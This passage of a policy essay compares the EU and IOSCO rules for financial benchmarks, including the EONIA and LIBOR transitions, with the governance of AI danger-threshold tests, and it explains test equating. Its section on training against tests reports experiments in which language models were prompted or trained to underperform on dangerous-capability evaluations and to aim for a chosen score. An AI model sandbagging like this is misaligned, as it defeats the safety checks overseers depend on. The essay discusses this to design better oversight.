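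Under Principle 10, the administrator periodically reviews whether the market behind the benchmark has changed enough to require a new method, or has shrunk so far that it can no longer support a credible benchmark. If a review leads to material revisions, the administrator publishes a summary of the review, including the reasons for the revisions.

Under Principle 12, an administrator that proposes a material change should publish its reasons, state exactly what will change and when, and give users enough notice to work out the effect and comment. It should then make available a summary of the comments and its replies. IOSCO does not define a material change or specify how many days' notice to give. Each administrator writes its own definition, and its oversight function decides whether a particular change meets it. An administrator could define the term narrowly to avoid consultations,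 but it would have to publish the definition in its procedures, where users could read it before signing a contract that depends on the benchmark.

Principle 13 deals with transition. An administrator should have a written policy for ending the benchmark and should encourage users to put fallbacks in their contracts, meaning terms that determine what replaces the benchmark if it changes materially or ends. IOSCO suggests that the policy might include:

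- criteria for choosing a credible alternative, such as how closely it matches the old benchmark
- publishing both benchmarks side by side for a time, so that old contracts can run out
- a procedure for the case where no suitable alternative exists
- a timetable that suits the length of the contracts and gives adequate notice.

Principle 17 calls for an independent internal or external auditor to check periodically that the administrator follows its stated method. The auditor should be external if conflicts of interest are serious enough.

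### The EU Benchmarks Regulation

The EU turned much of this into law through *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Benchmarks Regulation. The article numbers below are those in force since 1 January 2026.

| Subject | IOSCO Principle | EU article | What the EU rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 5 | 5 | A permanent oversight function that reviews the method at least once a year |
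| Periodic review | 10 | 11(4) | Repair or end a benchmark whose data no longer represent the market |
| Changes of method | 12 | 13 | Published procedures for consulting on material changes |
| Transition | 13 | 28 | Written plans by administrators and users |
| Audit | 17 | 7 | A yearly external audit for the most important benchmarks |

Article 13 closely follows IOSCO's text. Each administrator writes and publishes its own definition of a material change, gives advance notice with a clear time frame, and makes the comments and its replies accessible unless a commenter asks for confidentiality. The article sets no minimum notice period.

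Article 28, as reproduced by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), sets a stricter rule for users than IOSCO does. The administrator must publish a procedure for changing or ending its benchmark. Banks, insurers and other supervised firms that use the benchmark must also keep written plans for its change or end, name an alternative where feasible, explain why it is suitable, and reflect the plan in the fallback terms of their contracts. ESMA's *Written plans for cessation or material changes of a benchmark* (2017) confirms that this duty on firms applies from 1 January 2018. Requiring users to prepare as well is sensible because the administrator does not know what their contracts contain.

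### Forcing a benchmark to continue

Article 21 lets a regulator keep a "critical" benchmark in publication while its users still need it. A benchmark is critical if, for example, at least €500 billion of contracts depend on it. An administrator that wants to stop publishing one must tell its regulator at once and, within four weeks, submit an assessment of how to end the benchmark or hand it to somebody else. The regulator then has four weeks to make its own assessment. The administrator must keep publishing meanwhile, and the regulator can then compel it to continue for up to 12 months at a time.

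The version of the article that ESMA publishes limits the total to five years. The text adopted in 2016, still found in *Requirements for different types of benchmarks*, set the limit at 24 months. Lawmakers evidently came to think two years might be too short for the largest benchmarks.

A benchmark based on estimates also needs contributors to supply them. If a bank wants to leave the panel, Article 23 allows the regulator to keep it there for up to four weeks while the regulator assesses the damage to the benchmark. If the loss of data puts the benchmark at risk, the regulator can order banks to contribute beyond those four weeks, including banks that were never on the panel, but it cannot order them to trade. It can also require the administrator to change the benchmark's method.

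These powers give users more time to move off a benchmark, but a reluctant panel must keep estimating a market that may barely exist. Users may also delay leaving because the benchmark is still being published.

### Replacing a benchmark by law

Under Article 23b, the European Commission can designate a replacement benchmark that applies in existing contracts without the parties rewriting them. It can do this for critical benchmarks and for certain others whose end would seriously disrupt EU markets. The Commission can act once, for example, a regulator announces that a benchmark no longer reflects its market, or the administrator announces that it will stop providing the benchmark and nobody is taking over.

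The Commission's replacement applies only where a contract has no suitable fallback. A fallback is unsuitable if it provides no permanent replacement, or if it needs the consent of a third party who has refused. It is also unsuitable if the substitute it names no longer reflects the market that the old benchmark measured and using it could harm financial stability. For that last ground, an interested party must ask a national authority to assess the type of contract, and the authority consults those affected. If the authority finds the fallback unsuitable, a party to an individual contract must object to it at least three months before the benchmark ends. The replacement then applies only if the parties still have no agreement one working day before the benchmark ends.

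Parties can still agree on a different replacement after the Commission has chosen one. Before choosing, the Commission must hold a public consultation and take account of recommendations from the relevant central bank or its working group. National authorities have a similar power under Article 23c for benchmarks that are critical within one country.

### Narrower rules since 2026

For its first eight years, the Benchmarks Regulation applied to nearly every index used in the EU in a financial contract or to measure a fund. *Regulation (EU) 2025/914 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) narrowed this scope from 1 January 2026, on the grounds that the detailed duties had burdened small administrators out of proportion to the risk. Most of the rules, including those on oversight, consultation and cessation plans, now cover only critical benchmarks, "significant" ones and two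 kinds of climate benchmark, with special arrangements for some commodity prices. A benchmark is significant if at least €50 billion of contracts and funds depend on it, or if a regulator designates it because it has few substitutes and its failure would do serious harm. Administrators can apply to opt in if at least €20 billion depends on their benchmark.

This cut did not affect Articles 23a to 23c, so the power to replace a benchmark by law applies whether or not the benchmark was subject to the ordinary duties. The same reform lets regulators warn the public against a significant benchmark whose administrator has failed to obtain or keep authorisation. Supervised firms must then replace it in existing contracts within six months or publicly explain why they cannot. Regulators can allow continued use for six to 24 months to avoid serious disruption.

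Britain inherited the EU rules and has considered cutting them further. The UK government's *Future regulatory regime for benchmarks and benchmark administrators* (2025), a consultation that ran from 17 December 2025 to 11 March 2026, proposed to regulate only the benchmarks and administrators that the Treasury designates as a risk to the financial system. The government estimated that this could remove as many as 80 or 90% of administrators from regulation. Unlike the EU, it rejected an opt-in, because it did not want firms to gain an advantage by using a regulated benchmark instead of an unregulated one. It proposed to keep the emergency powers for designated benchmarks, and perhaps to extend them to those that do not rely on contributed estimates.

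Both reforms focus their procedures on benchmarks whose failure would hurt many people. Both consider more than the number and size of the contracts that depend on a benchmark, since a little-used one may still matter if its users have no alternative.

On 3 November 2025, IOSCO (2025) announced a final report on indices that use environmental, social and governance criteria. The report compares them with traditional benchmarks and with the 2013 Principles, and focuses on the vulnerabilities specific to them. Such an index selects companies partly by a definition of good conduct, so its administrator can change the result by revising that definition, even if no share price changes.

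### Why old contracts get a correction

The rules on transition share an aim known in finance as value neutrality, which means that a change to a benchmark should not move money between the parties to existing contracts. IOSCO's Principles instead name the continued integrity of the benchmark as the "overriding objective". But parallel publication, fallbacks and notice of changes mainly protect people who signed before the change, and Article 23b comes close to stating the aim directly. It requires the Commission, when designating a replacement, to set a spread adjustment, an amount added to the new rate to account for the effects of the switch.

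Neutrality can conflict with accuracy. Suppose an administrator finds that its rate has always been 0.1 percentage points too high. Correcting it makes the benchmark more accurate but costs the lender on a $10 million loan $10,000 a year, and that lender may have accepted a lower margin because the benchmark ran high. Usually, new contracts use the more accurate rate and old contracts use that rate plus a constant, though the constant is hard to choose.

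### EONIA

The simplest case is the euro's overnight rate. EONIA, the Euro Overnight Index Average, measured the interest that a panel of banks charged each other for unsecured overnight loans. That lending had dwindled, and EONIA's administrator concluded that the rate could not meet the requirements of the Benchmarks Regulation. The European Central Bank built a successor, the euro short-term rate (€STR), from the overnight borrowing that a larger group of banks reports to it every day. €STR includes borrowing from lenders such as money market funds, which accept lower interest, so it was lower than EONIA.

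The central bank measured the gap by taking the daily differences over the year to April 2019, discarding the highest and lowest 15%, and averaging the rest. The result was 8.5 basis points (0.085 percentage points). From 2 October 2019, the administrator redefined EONIA as €STR plus 8.5 basis points. The first €STR was −0.549%, which made EONIA −0.464%.

On a €100 million loan, leaving out the 8.5 basis point adjustment would have cost the lender about €236 a day, or roughly €86,000 a year. With the adjustment, contracts could keep using the name EONIA on almost the same financial terms. By the time EONIA ended on 3 January 2022, it had been defined as €STR plus 8.5 basis points for 27 months, so parties could switch to that formula without changing any payment. The Commission designated the same formula for contracts that the parties had not amended.

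Replacing EONIA in two steps made the change easier. The administrator first redefined the rate for all users on the same day, and users then had more than two years to rewrite their contracts. All the risk of shifting money between the parties to a contract came in the first step, when the redefinition fixed the gap between EONIA and its replacement, €STR, which had previously varied from day to day.

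### The spread on dollar LIBOR

The gap was wider and less stable for LIBOR. Its main dollar replacement is SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which measures the cost of borrowing overnight against US government bonds. Three-month LIBOR was higher because the lender lent for longer, had no collateral and risked the borrowing bank failing. That risk made the gap widen sharply whenever people worried about banks.

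The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body for the derivatives market, asked market participants how to set the adjustment. Respondents preferred a long historical record to the gap on the day of the switch, which could be unusual and which traders could try to influence. ISDA chose the median gap over the previous five years. Brief crises have little effect on a median. If five readings were 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.35 and 1.40 points, their median would be 0.26 and their mean 0.47.

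The calculation date was 5 March 2021, when the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator responsible for LIBOR, announced when each rate would end. For three-month dollar LIBOR, the median was 0.26161 percentage points. The rate was below 0.2% that day, so the permanent adjustment was larger than LIBOR itself. Using that day's gap instead of the median would have favoured borrowers for the life of their contracts.

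The $10 million loan described at the beginning charged LIBOR plus two points. If the three-month rate based on SOFR is 4%, the replacement rate is 4% + 0.26161% + 2% = 6.26161%. Interest for a 90-day quarter, on the 360-day year that dollar loans use, is $156,540. Without the 0.26161% adjustment it would be $150,000, and the lender would lose $6,540 a quarter to the borrower. How fair the result is depends on what LIBOR would have been if it had continued.

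| LIBOR, had it survived | Interest under LIBOR | Interest under the replacement | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.15% | $153,750 | $156,540 | Lender gains $2,790 |
| 4.26161% | $156,540 | $156,540 | None |
| 5.00% (banks under strain) | $175,000 | $156,540 | Borrower gains $18,460 |

A fixed spread is therefore neutral only when the gap equals its past median. Some regional American banks objected to SOFR for the reason in the last row. Their borrowing costs would rise in a crisis, while the interest they earned on loans tied to SOFR would not, and might fall as investors rushed into government bonds. A fixed spread cannot correct for that, because LIBOR measured the health of banks and SOFR does not. The case for the five-year median is mostly practical. It was hard to manipulate, anyone with the data could check it, and both sides knew it more than two years before most dollar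 contracts switched.

### Synthetic LIBOR

Some contracts could not switch in time, so the FCA had LIBOR's administrator publish a substitute under the old name, called "synthetic LIBOR", which did not use a panel of banks. In dollars it was a forward-looking rate based on SOFR, plus ISDA's fixed spread, so a three-month SOFR rate of 4% gave a synthetic LIBOR of 4.26161%. A contract that referred to "three-month LIBOR" could still be used, and the loan in the example would have charged the same interest as one that had switched.

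Synthetic rates for sterling and the yen began in January 2022. Synthetic dollar rates followed in July 2023, after the last dollar panel ended on 30 June. The FCA formally declared that the synthetic rates no longer represented the market LIBOR had measured, and barred firms from using them in new contracts. It ended the yen rates after one year and the last sterling rate in March 2024. LIBOR ended with the final dollar rates on 30 September 2024.

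A new version number helps people interpret a test score, but it would have defeated the purpose here because the old contracts identified the rate only by its name. The FCA avoided misleading people by restricting who could use the name and setting an end date. The UK government later called the emergency powers "instrumental" in winding LIBOR down.

### What went wrong

Many users put off replacing LIBOR. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, the head of the FCA, gave more than four years' notice that the regulator would stop pressing banks to contribute to LIBOR after 2021. Yet the industry committee that the Federal Reserve had convened to manage the change estimated that the volume of contracts tied to dollar LIBOR grew from about $200 trillion at the end of 2016 to more than $220 trillion at the end of 2020. LIBOR was still the easiest rate to trade, so each firm had reason to wait for others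 to move first. Publication of the main dollar rates eventually continued for another 18 months, until June 2023, so that more of the old contracts could expire.

The other major weakness was in fallback clauses, which set the rate to use when LIBOR was unavailable. Many contracts had one, but their drafters had planned for an interruption of only a day or two. A typical bond's terms required an agent to ask several banks for quotes and, if they declined, to use the last published rate. Once LIBOR ended permanently, those terms would have turned a floating rate into a fixed one. If the last rate was 5.5% and market rates then fell to 4%, the issuer of a $10 million bond would overpay by $150,000 a year until the bond matured.

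Amending such terms was often impractical because many American bonds required the consent of every holder. In March 2022, Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act, which put a SOFR-based rate, with the same fixed spreads, into contracts that lacked a workable fallback. The EU had created its own power to replace rates in contracts only in February 2021, less than a year before EONIA and most LIBOR rates ended. Legislatures were changing private contracts in bulk because the parties had not planned for an event that regulators had warned about for years.

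It is still unclear how much notice firms need before a benchmark ends. Firms have told the FCA that they could cope with 12 months' notice, and the UK government asked in its consultation what period would be sufficient. The LIBOR experience suggests that 12 months is enough only for contracts that already name a usable replacement. For other contracts, a longer deadline helps mainly by letting them expire, so it does little for a 30-year mortgage.

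## How AI threshold benchmarks differ from financial ones

Regulators have already tried the financial rules on benchmarks that determined payments on trillions of dollars of contracts, which makes those rules a natural model for AI testing. The argument for copying them has three stated premises and a conclusion:

1. People rely on the measure when they make decisions.
2. Whoever runs it or supplies its data may gain from a particular result.
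3. A change without warning harms the people who relied on the old version.
4. Therefore the administrator should give notice, consult users, accept oversight and plan for the benchmark's end.

The argument also assumes that the measure stays usable while these procedures run. LIBOR more or less did, since its last dollar rates ended seven years after Andrew Bailey's warning, but an AI test may become unusable much sooner.

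### Reliance, conflicts and surprise changes in AI testing

People rely on AI tests more loosely than on financial benchmarks. A cyber test determines no payments, but developers rely on it to plan a launch, and others rely on the result. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note on the American order, covers the implications for developers, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses that deploy AI tools. Regulators rely on benchmarks too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre review about 100 studies, notes that the AI Act gives benchmarks a role in showing that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure.

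The people with the most to lose may not know they are relying on an AI benchmark. A borrower could find "LIBOR" in the loan agreement, but a hospital has no document that names the NSA's benchmark, even though a released model might help someone attack its network.

Conflicts of interest are at least as serious as they were in finance. A bank could influence LIBOR only as one member of a panel. A developer that tests its own model under its own framework is the administrator, the supplier of the data and the party bound by the result, with no panel to dilute its influence. In Esposito and Zhang's model (*The Benchmark Ceiling*, 2026), a firm gains more from influencing a benchmark's design as the stakes attached to scores rise and as the design process becomes easier to influence. The firm can do this without falsifying anything, by influencing which capabilities the test covers and when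 the administrator retires unfavourable items.

In their model, firms want high scores. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a firm near the cutoff usually wants a low score, so it would gain by leaving out tasks that its AI system does well. The same firm may want high scores on other tests. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Such spending is a useful standard for judging how hard a company tried to elicit dangerous capabilities. If the company put far less effort into a danger test than into a test it wanted to do well on, a low score on the danger test would deserve little trust.

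IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) recommends controls on conflicts of interest, including pay policies that do not reward staff for the level of the benchmark, separate reporting lines where appropriate, and a channel for whistleblowers. These controls would suit an AI company almost unchanged. The pay rule is the hardest to apply, because staff who own shares may gain from an early launch regardless of their bonus terms.

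A government administrator has no model to sell, and IOSCO's principles for financial benchmarks exclude measures that a national authority runs for public policy purposes, such as inflation indices. The NSA's benchmark resembles those excluded measures. But a signals intelligence service may want early access to models that are good at hacking, and it could get access to more of them by lowering the cutoff. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, reads the order as Hickok does, with the NSA Director deciding which models qualify. If that reading is right, the agency that may want a lower cutoff also makes the designations.

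The premise about surprise changes holds only partly for AI. A developer that has booked customers and computing capacity for a launch suffers if the administrator tightens the test a week before. If the administrator loosens the test without telling anyone, the developer benefits and has no reason to complain, while the people exposed to the model don't find out. Advance notice can also do harm, because it gives a developer time to prepare its model for the new version of the test.

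Finance has a limited form of notice that avoids this problem. Under Article 27 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011* (2016), as retained in British law, an administrator must warn users from the outset that the benchmark may change or end and that this may affect their contracts. The administrator of an AI benchmark could give the same general warning without revealing anything about the next version.

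### Expert judgement and inertia

Financial and AI benchmarks both depend on experts, and both outlive their usefulness because people are used to them.

IOSCO warns that expert judgement can amplify conflicts of interest. It tells administrators to rank their sources of data, generally with completed transactions at the top and expert judgement at the bottom, and to explain with each published figure how far they relied on judgement. The administrator of an AI benchmark has no transactions to use, so it has more judgement to explain than a financial administrator does. Experts decide which tasks represent the danger, what counts as a correct answer and how to treat cheating. They often supply the human baseline too, as METR did for most of its longest tasks.

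It may also have trouble finding the experts. Esposito and Zhang argue that the hardest test items need people who know a field deeply and understand how AI systems fail, and that the cost of these items rises at an increasing rate as models improve. Their evidence is from micro1, a platform that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. Among more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals, those doing the hardest quarter of tasks were paid a premium over their main job that was about 28 percentage points higher than the premium for those doing the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This supports the claim that the skill is scarce, but it is weaker evidence about rising costs because it compares different tasks and does not track the price of a test item as models improve.

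A shortage of experts makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. If only a few dozen people can write good tests of advanced hacking, many of them will have worked for an AI developer, and a rule excluding everyone who had might leave nobody competent to write the test.

Financial and AI benchmarks are both subject to inertia. Evans and Abrantes-Metz (2013) observed during the LIBOR scandal that parties kept using flawed rates, "well-known warts and all, because they need something". Researchers keep using familiar AI tests for similar reasons. Eriksson and colleagues describe one study in which only a small minority of 3,765 benchmarks came into wide use, and another in which researchers had borrowed more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers from other domains. They also discuss ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that became a standard partly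 because a competition built on it was unexpectedly successful.

LIBOR was hard to replace because so many contracts named it, whereas a company can quickly replace a test in its own safety framework. The administrator of an AI benchmark may therefore keep an obsolete test only out of habit, or drop an inconvenient one too easily, and needs rules to prevent both.

### Harm to people outside the transaction

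When a financial administrator changes a rate, the change directly moves money between the parties to a contract. The switch from LIBOR to SOFR, for example, left lenders with more of the cost of a banking crisis. *A Case for AXI* (2025), which argues for a different replacement, cites an estimate that LIBOR borrowers would have paid 16.8 basis points to switch to SOFR. On a $10 million loan, that is $16,800 a year, which the two parties can negotiate over.

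If an AI administrator sets a cutoff too high, the harm may fall on people who have no contract with the developer and had no say in the test. The financial aim of value neutrality therefore has no use here, and the administrator should preserve the level of protection instead. When the administrator corrects an error and a developer loses a favourable result, no counterparty has gained unfairly from that loss, and adding a spread would not remedy it.

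Financial benchmarks can harm outsiders too, which makes the difference from AI benchmarks smaller. IOSCO gave the possible damage to "both investors and the real economy" as a reason for acting, and European regulators can force a critical benchmark to continue because its collapse would hurt people who never chose it. These outsiders mostly want what honest users want, a stable rate that nobody manipulates. An AI developer, however, may want to loosen a danger test in a way that outsiders would oppose if they knew about it. Consulting only the test's users would then leave out the people whose safety is at stake.

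### Continuity can hide a broken test

A borrower and a lender can use an imperfect interest rate as long as it is still published and neither of them can control it. Synthetic LIBOR no longer represented the market that LIBOR had measured, yet it worked because the contracts needed some agreed number. A test of an AI system's danger is useless once it no longer measures that danger. *Benchmarking is Broken (2025)* compares AI evaluation with credit rating agencies such as Moody's, and a rating is the closer analogy here because investors cannot use one that stays the same while the company behind it fails.

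Esposito and Zhang's model shows how a score can continue while its meaning decays. They write a model's score as

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*,

where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is systematic bias, for example from leaked answers, *ε* is random error and *B* is the validity of the benchmark. If validity falls by half, the variance of the random part quadruples. The average score can stay where it was, so a chart of results would show nothing wrong.

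Eriksson and colleagues retell a case from medicine in which bias made a score misleading. An AI system appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy, but it was detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance dropped by more than 20%. Until then, people would have taken a steady score as a sign that the system could still diagnose the condition equally well.

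The administrator of an AI benchmark should therefore put checking what the scores mean ahead of publishing an unbroken series of them. If the check fails, the administrator should end the series, even if this leaves a gap.

IOSCO's periodic reviews already cover part of this duty for financial benchmarks. A financial administrator can count transactions to see whether a market has become inactive, but no comparable count exists for dangerous capabilities. Gasser et al. (2026) point out in *AI's Measurement Trap* that few people evaluate models after release, so there is little evidence on whether pre-release tests remain accurate in use. An AI administrator that adopted IOSCO's review duty would also have to look for that evidence.

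### The two errors have unequal costs

When an interest rate is 0.1 percentage points too high, the borrower loses exactly what the lender gains, and the reverse is true when it is too low. A danger test can err by clearing a dangerous model or by delaying a safe one, and these two errors have different consequences.

Suppose 100 models score fairly near a cutoff and ten of them are dangerous. All numbers here are illustrative. The administrator can set the cutoff at 60% or 50%, and delaying one safe model causes one unit of harm.

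| | Cutoff at 60% | Cutoff at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models cleared | 3 | 1 |
| Safe models delayed | 9 | 27 |
| Total cost if clearing a dangerous model costs 1 unit | 12 | 28 |
| Total cost if clearing a dangerous model costs 20 units | 69 | 47 |

If clearing a dangerous model is as bad as delaying a safe one, the higher cutoff is better. If it is 20 times as bad, the lower cutoff is better, and at 9 times the two do equally well. More generally, safeguards are worth applying when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, where *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, *M* is the loss from clearing a dangerous model and *D* is the loss from delaying a safe one. This means *p* must exceed *D*/(*M* + *D*), which is just under 5% when *M* is 20 times *D*.

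The same figures matter for notice periods. At 20 to 1, keeping the 60% cutoff does extra harm equivalent to 22 needless delays per hundred models. If ten such models took the test during a notice period, the harm from waiting would equal 2.2 needless delays. A tightening correction should therefore usually take effect quickly, with consultation afterwards if necessary, while a loosening one can wait for review. Financial rules don't distinguish between the two directions, because one side gains and the other loses from any change in a rate.

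This reasoning depends on a ratio that nobody knows, so someone who assumes a large enough harm can justify almost any restriction. Delay can also hurt outsiders. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them, and delaying its release by a month leaves those flaws open longer. In a voluntary scheme, developers who face too many false alarms may stop submitting models.

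The ratio probably varies with the consequence and the kind of release. A false alarm does little harm under the voluntary American order and would do more under the mandatory reviews in the proposed American AI Security Act. Clearing a dangerous model is likely to do more lasting harm if the developer publishes its weights, the files that let anyone run it, because the developer can't recall them. An administrator should at least state the ratio it has assumed, so that others can challenge it.

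### Developers can train against the test

Traders who manipulated LIBOR falsified the data that went into it. An AI developer can instead change the model being measured, by training it on the test's material or on similar tasks. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Eriksson and colleagues report that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. The most likely explanation is that it had memorised the earlier answers.

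Training can also lower a score. In a 2024 experiment that Eriksson and colleagues describe, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while still doing well on harmless ones. They also found that further training could make models hide particular capabilities or aim for a particular score. Those models are long out of date, and the experiment didn't show that any developer had done this. But a developer that could choose its model's score could put that score just below any cutoff it knew.

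IOSCO wants the administrator of a financial benchmark to specify exactly what a proposed change entails. If the administrator of an AI benchmark followed this literally, it might help developers prepare for the next test. It would do better to publish the reason for the change, the date and the expected effect on scores, and keep the live tasks secret.

Financial benchmarks were gamed too, and the main remedy was to anchor them in real transactions, which cost money to fake. This suggests that AI testers should prefer evidence that is hard to fake. The remedy works only for high scores, though, because failure is easy to fake. Low scores need to be checked by testers with enough access to look for hidden ability. IOSCO also urged its members to make attempted manipulation of a benchmark an offence. A similar rule for AI could cover deliberate concealment of ability, although this would be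 hard to prove when weak elicitation produces the same low score.

### Old models can take the new test

Nobody can find out what LIBOR would have been in 2015 under different rules. An administrator can reprocess old records, as the European Central Bank did when it compared €STR with EONIA for a period before €STR's launch. But those records show what banks did under the old arrangements, and banks might have borrowed and lent differently under new ones.

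A stored AI model does not change in response to new rules, so an administrator that has kept the model's files can run it on both versions of a test in the same harness and see how much the revision altered the result. If the developer finished training the model before anyone wrote the new tasks, the model cannot have memorised them, so memorisation cannot distort its new score as it may have distorted the old one.

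This ability can replace much of what finance achieves by publishing two benchmarks side by side for years. The administrator could complete the parallel run in weeks, before the new version affects any release. To allow this, a developer would have to store each tested model, or keep it available to the administrator, after withdrawing it from sale.

Re-testing old models is difficult in practice. Developers may already have withdrawn them, as METR found when it revised its suite. Those still available may be too weak to help. If every stored model scores 20% on both versions, comparing the scores reveals little about a cutoff at 60%. The models near the cutoff are the recent ones, which developers guard most closely. Re-testing also takes staff and computing time away from new models. Eriksson and colleagues cite research that found some benchmark evaluations take weeks or months.

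### Notice may outlast the test

METR released its revised task suite in January, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If METR had owed its users the 12 months' notice that financial firms have said they can cope with, notice of a replacement given that January would still have had eight months to run in May, when the new suite could no longer reliably measure the strongest models.

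An AI administrator therefore needs to settle more in advance. While the test still works, it can consult on what evidence should trigger a change, which replacement should be ready and which safeguards should apply in between. It can then act within days or weeks of a trigger. Gasser et al. make a related case for oversight bodies that can examine and revise their instruments while using them, instead of waiting for each one to fail.

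Quick revision makes abuse easier, because outsiders have less time to notice that a change suits the administrator or a favoured company. It may also be unnecessary, because a test that has become too easy can still be useful. Esposito and Zhang count an item as most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, which is the right standard for ranking those models. But a threshold benchmark only has to separate models above the cutoff from those below it. If the cutoff is 60% and every new model scores 97%, the test no longer ranks them, but it still puts them all on the side that triggers safeguards. Leaked answers might account for some of those scores, but triggering safeguards by mistake is usually less harmful than failing to trigger them when they are needed.

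A long notice period is therefore a bigger problem for a high cutoff that models are approaching, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold, than for a low one they have already passed. A test that cannot distinguish a High model from a Critical one would be useless for deciding whether a model has reached that threshold, and a year is too long to wait for a replacement.

### Which financial duties to keep

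The marks below are inferences from this comparison. Neither IOSCO nor the EU wrote these duties with AI tests in mind.

| Financial duty | Mark | For an AI threshold benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Name one administrator responsible for the whole benchmark | Keep | Include the harness, elicitation and scoring |
| Disclose and control conflicts of interest | Keep | Cover staff shares and launch bonuses |
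| Explain the use of expert judgement | Keep | Expect more of it, including in the human baseline |
| Hear complaints independently | Keep | Let outsiders complain as well as developers |
| Keep records and submit to audit | Keep | Store the models' answers and, where possible, the models |
| Plan for the benchmark's end | Keep | Name a fallback that leaves safeguards in place |
| Maintain an oversight function | Alter | Add people who bear the risk but do not use the test |
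| Review the benchmark periodically | Alter | Review whenever scores or new evidence call its meaning into doubt |
| Consult on the details of a material change | Alter | Publish the reason and effect, and protect live tasks |
| Give advance notice of a change | Alter | Make tightening changes quickly and loosening ones slowly |
| Publish old and new benchmarks in parallel | Alter | Run stored models on both versions before switching |
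| Anchor the benchmark in market transactions | Drop | Require evidence that the tasks reflect the danger |
| Compensate for a change with a spread adjustment | Drop | Preserve the level of protection instead |
| Force a failing benchmark to continue | Drop | Continue the safeguards and withdraw the test |

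## Keeping a threshold's meaning when the test changes

When an administrator replaces a threshold benchmark with a new version, it has to decide where to set the new cutoff. It could keep the same score, so that a cutoff of 60 stays at 60. It could choose a cutoff so that the same models trigger safeguards as before. Or it could keep the same level of danger, so that safeguards still begin where a model becomes able to do serious harm.

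These aims can conflict. Suppose five reference models take both versions of a test, and the new version is harder.

| Reference model | Old version (%) | New version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 14 |
| B | 42 | 24 |
| C | 55 | 35 |
| D | 64 | 43 |
| E | 75 | 53 |

With the old cutoff of 60, models D and E trigger safeguards. If the administrator keeps 60 on the new version, none of the five models does. To keep the same results, the administrator must set the cutoff above 35 and no higher than 43. But suppose someone has since released a free tool that lets model C carry out attacks it used to fail at. For the cutoff to mark the same level of danger as before, it must then be 35 or lower, so that C triggers safeguards too.

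Keeping the same cutoff score is right only if the two versions of the test are equally hard. Keeping the same results is a statistical problem that educational testers solve by equating, which means converting scores on one version into scores on the other. Keeping the same level of danger requires evidence from outside the test. Administrators often equate and hope that this also preserves the level of danger. It does if the old cutoff was in the right place and the danger at a given level of ability has not changed. If the old cutoff was wrong, equating carries the mistake over to the new version.

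### How equating works

Testing organisations regularly write new versions of an exam because questions leak once enough people have seen them. The versions are rarely equally hard. Albano (2016) describes the main ways to compare them in *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to a software package for equating.

The simplest way to compare the two versions is to give both to the same test-takers, so that any difference between the two sets of scores must come from the tests. With people, practice or tiredness can affect the second sitting, so testers often have half the group take the new version first. A stored AI model has neither problem if the administrator clears its memory between runs.

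When the groups differ, testers put a set of shared questions, called common items or an anchor, in both versions. Suppose some old models averaged 50% on the old version and 40% on the shared questions, while some newer models averaged 50% on the new version and 60% on the shared questions. The newer models are stronger, so the new version must be harder, even though the two groups had the same overall average. This method helps when a developer has withdrawn the old models and the administrator has kept only their answers.

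Linear equating then matches scores that are equally far from the average, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how spread out the scores are). If *m* is the average and *s* the standard deviation on each version, an old score *x* becomes

*y* = *m*(new) + [*s*(new)/*s*(old)] × (*x* − *m*(old)).

The five reference models averaged 53.2 on the old version (standard deviation 15.9) and 33.8 on the new one (standard deviation 13.7). The ratio of the new standard deviation to the old is 0.865, so the old cutoff of 60 becomes 33.8 + 0.865 × (60 − 53.2), or about 39.7.

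Equipercentile equating instead finds the share of test-takers who score below a given mark on the old version, then the mark on the new version with the same share below it. In the example, 60 is five-ninths of the way from model C's 55 to model D's 64, so the equivalent mark is five-ninths of the way between their new scores of 35 and 43. That gives 39.4, close to the linear result. The equipercentile method can account for a difference in difficulty that varies along the scale, but as Albano notes, it is more vulnerable to sampling error because it estimates a separate value for each possible score.

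Equating has to be symmetric, so that converting a score to the new scale and back gives the original score. Ordinary regression doesn't meet this requirement, because it pulls predictions towards the average. If the correlation between the two versions were 0.9, regression would turn an old score of 60 into a new score of 39.1, and regressing 39.1 back would give 58.7.

Five reference models is a very small sample. When Cambridge Assessment compared equating methods, its samples ranged from 50 to 2,000 candidates. An administrator can at least check whether the result depends heavily on one model by leaving out each in turn. Here, that gives cutoffs between 39.4 and 39.8, which is reassuring, but real data will seldom be this consistent. If model D had scored 49 on the new version instead of 43, the cutoff would have been 41.3.

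Kim, Livingston and Lewis ran an experiment on using data from earlier conversions to make up for a small sample. According to a publication list from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2026), this improved accuracy for samples of 50 or fewer when the new version was about as hard as the old one. When the new version was much harder, it made the conversion less accurate. The method may therefore work poorly for AI, where administrators often replace a test because they need a much harder one.

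### The error around a cutoff

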